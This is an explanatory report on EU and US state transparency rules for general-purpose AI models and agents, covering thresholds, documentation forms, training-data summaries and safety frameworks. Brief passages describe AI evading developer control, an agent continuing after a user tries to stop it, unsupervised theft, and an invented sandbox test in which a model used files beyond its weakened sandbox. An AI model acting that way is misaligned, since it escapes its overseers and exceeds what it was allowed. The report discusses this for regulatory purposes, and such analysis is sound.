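# Transparency rules for general-purpose AI models and AI agents

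## What do AI transparency rules cover, and whom do they bind?

AI transparency rules are laws and official codes that require AI developers to disclose what data went into their products, what the products can do, which risks they found in testing and what went wrong after release. Most of these rules are recent. The European Union has the broadest set in its AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The US Congress has passed no comparable law, but California, New York and Illinois have written their own for the companies that train the most powerful models.

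AI companies have moved from chatbots that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks. An AI agent takes in information and acts on its surroundings with limited human direction. It might book a flight, rewrite a company's software or pay an invoice. It is not obvious how far rules about models apply to agents, and the answer depends on what an agent consists of.

### The parts of an agent

A furniture retailer, for example, might put an agent on its website to handle complaints. The agent contains a general-purpose model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text and other data to produce language, code or images on almost any subject. By itself, the model only turns an input into an output. A software company adds several other parts to make it an agent.

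Instructions, usually a text that the model receives before each conversation, describe the job, such as being polite and offering a repair before a refund. Tools are other programs that the model can trigger. The model writes a request in a fixed format (a "function call"), ordinary software executes it and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. Permissions determine what those tools may touch; the retailer's agent might be allowed to read any order and refund up to €200 without asking anybody. Memory holds notes from earlier steps or conversations, and the interface is where people or other programs reach the agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry on its help site for companies, mentions the model, the interface and function calls, but not permissions or memory.

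The customer with a broken chair can see almost none of this from the chat window. They cannot tell whose model is answering or whether its instructions favour the shop. The retailer may not know how often the model fails to follow instructions, because the company that trained it ran the tests. Public authorities worry about what someone could do with the same model, given other tools and a worse purpose.

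California's 2025 law SB 53, available in a public archive of AI legislation as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), opens with the legislature's reasons for passing it. The legislators found that leading developers already published safety documents voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. They named dangers including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the strategy as starting with structured disclosure to gather the evidence that later regulation would need. The legislators acknowledged that disclosure does not make a model safe, and wrote that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

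### Four audiences

The retailer, its customer and the authorities want different information, and the law gives them access to it in different ways. There are four audiences in all.

Transparency rules require developers to publish some documents online and to send more sensitive material to regulators. In California, a large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and a transparency report whenever it releases a new model of the most powerful class. Developers send reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from models they use internally, to California's Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot obtain these reports and summaries under the state's public records law.

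Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that California makes model reports public, while comparable EU disclosures go to the regulator. This contrast is fair for risk assessments but less so for training data, since EU providers must publish a summary of the content they trained on, as guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain.

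Business customers are the third audience. A software company that builds an agent on another company's model needs to know the model's abilities and limits, and EU law requires the model's developer to provide documentation for that purpose. The last audience, the people who interact with the agent, gets the least information. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, they should be told that they are talking to a machine. In principle, they can also read a developer's safety report on its website, but they can't tell which report to read if they don't know which model the agent uses.

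### Thresholds and legal roles

EU law distinguishes AI models from AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the Act's definitions, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) is a component of such systems. It shows "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different applications. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

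"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission offers a rule of thumb based on the total amount of computation used in training. This is counted in floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on these models, training with more than 10^23 operations, together with the ability to generate language or turn text into images or video, indicates a GPAI model.

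A threshold a hundred times higher, at 10^25 operations, has legal force. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which classifies these models, presumes that any model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. Such a model is a GPAI model with systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties of testing, risk management and incident reporting. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a legal blog post, notes that a provider can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's actual capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk.

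The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The criteria include the model's level of autonomy and its use of tools, so a fairly small model that works unusually well as an agent could qualify. The Commission may also change the thresholds as better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computing power.

The three US states set a higher threshold. California defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote that state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same number. All three laws place heavier duties on a "large frontier developer",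 which is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, whether or not the revenue came from AI.

Some invented cases show how the lines interact:

- A company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The EU presumes systemic risk, and none of the state laws applies.
- A start-up with $200 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. In the three states it must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it needs no frontier AI framework.
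- A company with $5 billion in revenue trains the same model. It owes everything.

In New York and Illinois, the civil penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large frontier developers. A heavily funded start-up with little revenue would therefore have duties but face no fine for neglecting them.

The rules use computing power to decide which models they cover, even though people fear what a model can do, mostly because a developer can estimate computing power before training begins. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it and whether outsiders could verify the answer. A test of capabilities would track the danger better, but companies would find it harder to predict whether they were covered, and outsiders would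 find it harder to check.

The EU also distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. In the simplest arrangement, the software company is the provider of the complaints agent, the retailer is its deployer, and the customer at home is neither. But if the retailer commissions the agent and runs it under its own brand, the retailer may be the provider. The US state laws use "deploy" differently, to mean making a model available to others. An American developer therefore deploys its model under state law by releasing it, but that release doesn't make it a deployer under EU law.

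Developers are rarely exempt from these rules because they are based elsewhere. Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), binds providers who place systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based. New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states together have in effect set a national standard, since developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

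### Where agents fit in

None of these categories is "AI agent". In September 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how the AI Act would regulate agents (Bertuzzi, 2025, *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, gave the Commission's initial views, but according to MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, they left unclear whether an agent always counts as an AI system.

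The entry on agents on the European Commission's help site now gives the fullest account of how the Act applies to them. An agent typically contains at least one GPAI model, and it is also an AI system because it usually has an interface. The rules for models and for systems therefore both apply, and agents are not a separate category. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities cover agents, and may require safeguards in their design. Article 50 applies if the agent interacts with people or generates content. An agent with a high-risk purpose will have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems once those take effect. The provider of a model with systemic risk must consider the model's autonomy and its use in agents when managing risk.

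The Commission hedges its position. It says it writes "typically" because people use "agent" for different kinds of thing and no law defines the word, and it calls its regulatory thinking "only preliminary at this stage". ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a law firm's note from May, describes the help site as express confirmation that the Act covers agents in full. That goes a little beyond the Commission's wording, though the gap is probably small. An agent that runs in the background with no chat window still infers outputs from inputs and changes its surroundings, which is most of what the definition of an AI system requires.

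The word has since entered the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds a list of technology codes for the bodies that will certify some high-risk systems. One code covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". The code helps define what a certifier is competent to examine, but it creates no duty for anyone who builds an agent.

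Another change in the same law, with more practical effect, gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive authority over most AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying GPAI model. National authorities supervise the rest. Two agents that do the same job on the same model can therefore have different regulators if the model's developer built one and a customer built the other.

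The state laws have no category for agents either, but they do address autonomous action. All three define "catastrophic risk" to include a frontier model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user, if the result could be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. An agent's tools are other software, so after an accident, whether the harm falls under the definition could depend on whether the model or its surroundings caused it.

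### What applies when

| Rules | Who must comply | Start | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for GPAI models | Providers of GPAI models; more for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 | In force |
| EU Article 50 (telling people about AI) | Providers and some deployers of AI systems | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of AI systems with high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Postponed |
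| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; more for large ones | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers; more for large ones | 1 January 2027 | Signed, not yet in effect |
| Illinois Act (SB 315) | Frontier developers; more for large ones | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Signed, not yet in effect |

Providers whose GPAI models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply with the AI Act, according to Stieffatre's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. For newer models, the duties have applied since 2025, but the European Commission could not penalize providers during the first year and instead held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes these talks as still its preferred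 tool, though since August 2026 it can also demand information and access to a model, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn.

The European Union's amending law postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise compliance were behind schedule. It did not change the GPAI duties. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out that it also kept the general starting date of Article 50. Its only concession on that article gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with a duty to mark AI-generated content.

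New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it put broad duties on developers without being specific enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the March 2026 amendments addressed this objection by aligning the text with California's law.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the law's yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start a year later. The statute sets no separate date for transparency reports or incident reports, so these presumably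 start with the Act in January 2027. Yet a large developer's transparency report must summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois will not require until 2028. This gap should cause little trouble, because California already requires a framework.

### The weight falls on the model

Suppose the furniture retailer's agent runs on a model from one of the largest developers, and a software firm with forty employees built the rest. By January 2027, all three states will require the developer to publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the authorities of critical safety incidents. California and New York will also require the developer to publish a framework. In the EU, the developer must document the model, assess its systemic risks and deal with the AI Office.

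The software firm has far less to do. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself used, or intends to use, in training. Illinois also limits the term to those who train frontier models. A firm that buys access to a finished model does no such training, so none of the three laws covers it, whatever tools and permissions it gives the agent. In the EU, the software firm is the provider of an AI system, and its main duty for a complaints agent is to ensure that customers know they are dealing with AI.

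The high-risk rules are the main exception, since they apply to finished systems and will require a lot of their providers. Whether they apply depends on what the system is for. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide from an industry foundation for agent software, gives the example of an agent that summarises documents. Few requirements may apply to this agent until somebody connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. It may then become high-risk, even if the model inside is the same. The high-risk requirements do not apply before December 2027.

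There is a decent case for focusing the rules on the model, because dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, come largely from training, and one developer's disclosures can inform every firm that builds on its model. California's legislators also said they wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. But the €200 refund limit, the access to customers' orders and the decision about when a human must approve a step all come after the developer has supplied the model. No rule in the table requires anyone to tell the public which tools an agent has, or what it may do with them on its own, unless the agent has a high-risk use.

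## What must developers document about the model inside an agent?

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a GPAI model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Only the summary has to be public. For the furniture retailer's complaints agent, all four duties fall on the company that trained the model, and the software firm that built the rest of the agent is one of the companies it must inform.

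### Documents for authorities and for builders

The technical documentation covers how the provider trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents. The European Commission's online text of *Article 53* requires the provider to keep the documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Providers do not have to submit anything when they release a model, so an authority sees the documentation only if it asks. Authorities that receive it must keep it confidential.

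Companies that want to put the model into a product get a different document. It should give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum information that a model's provider must give builders. This includes the model's intended tasks, the types of system it can go into, its acceptable use policy, its licence, its number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. One item comes close to describing an agent, since it requires the provider to explain how the model can work with outside hardware and software, which includes an agent's tools. That item applies only "where applicable", and the duty to inform builders does not override the protection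 of trade secrets and confidential business information.

### The Model Documentation Form

Providers can show that they comply by following the GPAI Code. The transparency chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) sets out three measures for these two documentation duties and includes a form to fill in. A provider that has not signed this chapter must show the Commission in some other way that it complies. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz note in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) that Elon Musk's xAI is in this position, because it signed the Code's safety chapter but not the one on transparency.

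The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has just under forty fields, each marked with crosses to show who the information is for. Those building on the model should receive the fields marked for them without having to ask. Authorities must request theirs through the AI Office, state the legal basis and purpose of the request, and ask only for what they strictly need.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
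|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, release date, architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses, suitable types of system, acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | As a range | As a range |
| How to integrate the model, required hardware and software | No | No | Yes |
| Training process and reasons for the main design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
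| Type and origin of the data, and how the provider cleaned it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data, checks for illegal content and bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computation used in training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used in training, computation used in operation | Yes | Yes | No |

Answers on the form can be short. The recommended length is 20 words for the architecture, 100 for the means of integration, 200 for the intended uses and 400 for the training process. A developer with good records could probably complete the form in a few days.

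The form has no field for evaluation results, although Article 53 counts them as part of the technical documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk report their safety evaluations to the AI Office separately. The software firm can learn from the form what the model is meant for, but to find out how reliably the model does it, the firm has to run its own tests or read what the developer has chosen to publish.

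### Open-source models

Providers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties, but still need a copyright policy and a training summary. To qualify, a provider must license the model so that people can access, use, modify and distribute it. It must also publish the parameters and information on the model's architecture and how to use it. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that, under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a provider that monetises the model loses the exemption.

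The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and gives it away must therefore provide authorities and builders with the same documents as a company that sells access. But a software firm that builds on a small open model may have no right to the Annex XII information. It can still read what the provider had to publish to qualify for the exemption, though this need not include the model's limitations.

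Hugging Face is the largest platform for sharing such models. In *Studying AI Act Mentions* (November 2026), Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold looked there for signs that developers were responding to the Act. They collected the platform's public repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible, and searched more than 4.2 million description pages, known as cards. Two people classified the 2,000 matches by hand. Many were false, some because "aia" is also the code for the Arosi language. Removing the false matches left 1,394 cards, or about 0.03% of the total.

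Of these, 1,129 made a claim about compliance or responsibility, typically in a sentence or a paragraph. Some owners wrote that they complied, but few explained how. Others passed responsibility to whoever used the model. One owner argued that a model was not a GPAI model because its training took fewer than 10^23 operations, mistaking the Commission's rule of thumb for a limit in the Act.

The tiny percentage is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because many uploads are probably too narrow to count as GPAI models, a card can contain the required information without naming the Act, and companies may handle legal matters elsewhere. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some publishers rely on the open-source exemption, but warn that publishing a model on Hugging Face is not enough to qualify. Earlier research they review found that fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had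 a card.

### Copyright and the training summary

EU copyright law lets companies mine texts and other works for data unless the owner has reserved that right. Article 53 requires a provider to have a policy for detecting and respecting such reservations. The provider does not have to publish the policy, but its public training summary must describe the measures it took.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what the summary must contain. The provider must publish the summary on its website, and wherever else it distributes the model, by the day the model enters the EU market. If the provider trains the model further, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data would materially change it.

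The required detail depends on where the data came from:

- For free public datasets, the provider names and links each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images.
- For websites that it crawled itself, it lists the domain names in the top 10% by volume of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
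- For data under a commercial licence, it only has to confirm that such deals exist and tick the type of content, since the rightsholders already know about them.
- For data from its own users, it states whether it trained on their interactions with the model or with its other products, and describes those products.
- For synthetic data, meaning the output of other AI models, it names the models if they are on the market.

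The summary gives the total size only within three broad bands, and the provider can keep the exact mix of sources to itself.

For months the largest developers did not use the template. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, a commentary from the digital rights group Open Future, describes how OpenAI and Google released new models in the second half of 2025 with only very brief notes on training data. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched the web, model repositories and companies' legal pages, and found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft.

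They graded the five documents against 242 weighted criteria, with one evaluator scoring each document and a second checking the result. The best document earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. It covers the Apertus models from the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model got a D and an F. Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by saying that it follows the relevant laws on personal information.

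Far more summaries exist now. The same research group in Dublin, the AI Accountability Lab, had counted 80 on its website *GPAI Training Transparency* by the start of December 2026. The website also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This list is preliminary, and a related model's summary may cover a few of them. The AI Office is looking into such gaps.

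Small developers with open data still do best. One summary from Pleias, a French company, has an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. The summary for GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a C and a D+. A low grade does not prove a breach of the law, because the researchers also give credit for optional fields.

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on the EU market on 23 April 2026, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. The summary puts the text data at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the top size band. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and it doesn't specify which release. In the field for crawled domain names, OpenAI wrote that they include technical repositories,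 government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals", but gave no actual domain names.

OpenAI is not unusual in this. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), an August review by the AI Accountability Lab, reported that no provider had identified the specific websites it crawled. The summaries therefore don't help a newspaper find out whether its site was used, although the template was designed with rightsholders in mind. The Commission recommends that providers answer such questions on request, but does not require it.

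### California's AB 2013 and the trade-secret objection

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which is separate from SB 53. It was signed in September 2024 and has been in effect since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems or services that are publicly available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide that quotes a court's account of the law, the summary must address twelve listed topics. It need not identify individual works. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator, who might find the name of a dataset and the period of collection, but no searchable list of drawings.

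AB 2013 applies to a system or service, whereas the EU summary applies to a model, so AB 2013 could cover a customer-facing agent that writes text. But it only requires developers to document training data, which does not include the agent's tools and permissions.

xAI sued California's attorney general three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, in which xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that it was unconstitutional. The company's reasoning is that datasets are valuable precisely because competitors do not know what is in them. A developer may spend a great deal on finding good sources, and a rival that reads the list can go straight to them.

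On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement of AB 2013 against xAI while the case continues. *When Courts Become the Regulator*, an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker, stresses that Bernal did not declare the law constitutional and held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so the law remains enforceable.

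Opponents of the suit dispute that the information belongs to xAI. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, an advocacy group's guide to the case, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for personal data and copyrighted material it obtained from other people, and says Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting the law, argues that a few large companies control what anyone can learn about these systems, and that users need more information to make decisions as consumers and citizens.

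The objection would be strong against a law that required developers to list all their sources and the weight given to each, but neither AB 2013 nor the EU template requires that much. xAI has published EU summaries for two of its models, including Grok 4.5, so it can evidently describe its data in some detail without ruining its business. However, those summaries received middling grades, and companies may find summaries harmless only if they tell outsiders very little.

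Developers had become less open before they could be fined in Europe for breaching any of these duties. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly score of how much AI companies publish about their models, gave them an average of about 41 out of 100. The average was 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, the first year. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the ranking. The researchers think these companies all have a reason to avoid the bottom but no reason to stand out.

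Scores partly reflect effort, since companies that prepared their own reports for the Index did considerably better. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66. The Index counts only public information, so a confidential file for the AI Office, however good, would not raise a company's score.

### What the forms record about an agent

The complaints agent is a fair test because the Model Documentation Form gives customer support as an example of an intended use. The table compares the agent's parts with the form and Annex XII.

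| Part of the agent | What the documents record | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Types and maximum size of input and output, intended uses, suitable types of system, origin of training data | Test results, behaviour over long tasks |
| Instructions | The acceptable use policy that the software firm must respect | What the agent has been told to do |
| Tools | How to integrate the model and, under Annex XII, how it can interact with outside software | Which tools the agent has, how often the model misuses them |
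| Permissions | Nothing | The €200 refund limit, access to orders, steps that need human approval |
| Memory | The maximum size of input, which limits how much the model can take in at once | What the agent stores and for how long |

The software firm can learn from these documents whether the model accepts a photograph of a broken chair and roughly how long a complaint it can read. The firm may also learn how the model triggers other programs, but the form has no separate field for Annex XII's item on outside software. The closest field is the 100-word description of the means of integration. A developer could fill it in with a few sentences and a link to its programming guide, and the firm would still not know how often the model sends a refund to the wrong order.

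The more serious omission is performance on long tasks. A model that handles one message well may stop applying the shop's refund rules after fifty steps, or repeat a payment because it fails to account for the first. The form lists "autonomous systems" among the types of system a model might be built into, but has no field for how the model performs in one. Yet the European Commission treats autonomy and tool use as possible grounds for designating a model as having systemic risk.

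The training summary has a similar gap. It covers data from every stage of training, but the Commission's notice excludes material a model retrieves while working, unless the model learns from it. The mandatory part therefore doesn't cover the customer's order history or the web pages an agent reads during a task. Interactions with agents can enter the summary later if they are used as training data. In its document for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says it may train on interactions with Codex, its coding agent, but doesn't say how much of the data came from them.

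Some of these gaps exist because several companies share the work. The model's developer cannot document a refund limit that the retailer will set next year, so the duty to describe it would have to fall on the software firm or the retailer. But the developer can measure how a model uses tools and how its error rate changes as tasks get longer. Article 53 allows the Commission to amend Annexes XI and XII as the technology develops, so the Commission could add such measurements to the required documentation without amending the rest of the Act.

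## What must developers publish about risks and safety tests?

The rules on risks and safety tests cover only the most powerful models, and mainly very large harms. California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to publish how they look for catastrophic risks and to summarise what they found. Other frontier developers must publish only basic facts about each model. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires testing, but developers send most of the resulting reports to the AI Office in confidence.

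### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk combines a scale of harm with a kind of conduct. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. In that incident, a frontier model must do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
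- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

The risk must also be foreseeable and material. The statute requires both the specified scale of harm and one of the specified kinds of conduct. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, wrongly lists these as alternatives, which would make the law far broader.

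The part about unsupervised crime fits agents best. Theft includes theft by false pretences, which is obtaining property by lying. If a sales agent tricked six million shoppers out of $200 each, the loss would be $1.2 billion, but the law would count it only if all those thefts made up a single incident. The statute does not define "meaningful" oversight, so if an employee approves an agent's actions in batches without reading them, it's unclear whether that counts.

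The threshold for loss of control is similarly high. An agent that keeps working after its user has tried to stop it may be evading control, but the risk is catastrophic only if the consequences could reach the same scale. Wrong payments, deleted files and leaked customer records will nearly always be too small to qualify, and the laws do not require developers to publish anything about them.

The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, as well as information that anyone could find in much the same form without an AI model. The second exclusion helps the developer of a chatbot that repeats information from a chemistry textbook, but it matters less for an agent, because the danger lies mostly in what the agent does.

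### The frontier AI framework

Only large frontier developers need a frontier AI framework. In California, it must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

1. following national, international and industry standards
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards according to the results
4. reviewing the results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
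5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. protecting the weights, or parameters, of unreleased models from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure that staff carry all of this out
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from models that get round oversight

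The law lists the topics developers must address but lets each company decide how to address them. Two developers could both address hacking, for example, even if one set its threshold at a model that helps a beginner break into a poorly protected network and the other set it at a model that breaks into a well-defended network without help.

A developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, which makes the company's own promises legal duties and gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise little. An early dispute under SB 53, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, was about whether the company had kept its promises. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must review the framework at least once a year.

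Companies published safety frameworks before any law required them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, reports that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. A single framework can probably meet the requirements of several laws. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has written a template for an imaginary developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU's GPAI Code and to a lesser extent on SB 53.

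### The transparency report

Each transparency report covers one model. The developer must publish it before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly so they can develop or evaluate it does not count as a release.

Every frontier developer must publish seven basic facts, and large ones must also publish four summaries about risk. The statute requires the summaries only from large developers, although the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer applies that requirement to all frontier developers. The answers in the table's last column are invented, and are as short as a developer might risk making them.

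| Item in SB 53 | Who must publish it | A very short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | All | A web address |
| A way for people to contact the developer | All | An email address |
| Release date | All | "1 March 2027" |
| Languages | All | "English, French and 30 others" |
| Types of output | All | "Text and code" |
| Intended uses | All | "Programming and office work" |
| General restrictions on use | All | "No weapons work" |
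| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Large | "We tested for weapons knowledge, hacking and evasion of control" |
| Results of the assessments | Large | "The model stayed below all our thresholds" |
| Extent of third-party evaluators' involvement | Large | "One outside firm tested hacking for two weeks" |
| Other steps taken under the framework | Large | "Our safety committee approved the release" |

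The statute sets no minimum length and doesn't require any figures, though a regulator might still find these short answers too thin. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The answers would be lawful only if the tests they describe had taken place.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

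The list does not cover tools or permissions. A developer that connects an existing model to its users' bank accounts has not necessarily modified the model, so it may not have to publish a new report. Each developer defines in its own framework what counts as a substantial modification.

### An invented system card against the list

Developers may publish much more than the table's last column lists. SB 53 lets them put the required information in a larger document such as a system card, which is a developer's own account of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. For example, a large developer releasing a new model meant for agents could include the required information in a system card that also covers its tests of autonomous behaviour.

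A company of this size can easily supply the basic facts, so the four risk summaries are the harder requirement. For the assessments, the developer describes a test in which the model worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, whose barriers the testers had deliberately weakened. This kind of test is directly relevant to the law's concern with models that evade control.

The developer rates the risk as low and reports that the model used files from outside the sandbox in 4% of scenarios, compared with 30% for its previous model. A summary that gave only the "low" rating would arguably have satisfied SB 53. The comparison is the most informative part because it shows a large change on the same test, but no state law requires developers to make such comparisons.

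The developer names one outside research group that examined the model for three weeks before release. SB 53 only requires developers to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers need not publish the evaluators' conclusions or say what access the evaluators had.

The last item, other steps taken under the framework, depends on what the developer's own framework promises, so a reader can check it only by comparing that framework with the system card. A retailer choosing a model for its complaints agent is unlikely to do this, but a journalist or competitor might.

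This system card would exceed SB 53's requirements for reporting assessments and results. But the retailer would still want to know how often the model breaks an ordinary shop's rules, which is not a catastrophic risk.

### What New York and Illinois change

The lists in the other two laws have almost the same wording. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's law says "approaches". The difference could matter in court, because a company can approach a problem without doing much about it.

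New York can also more easily make the duties specific. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the state's Department of Financial Services may adopt any rules needed to implement the Act, while California's law gives its agency no such broad power. The department could therefore specify what a useful risk summary contains without new legislation.

Illinois requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which the General Assembly included to help outsiders verify developers' claims. This would let researchers collect summaries from many developers automatically, but it will be less useful for comparing models if each developer runs different tests. Illinois also doesn't count sharing a model mainly for research as deployment, and it adds a yearly independent audit.

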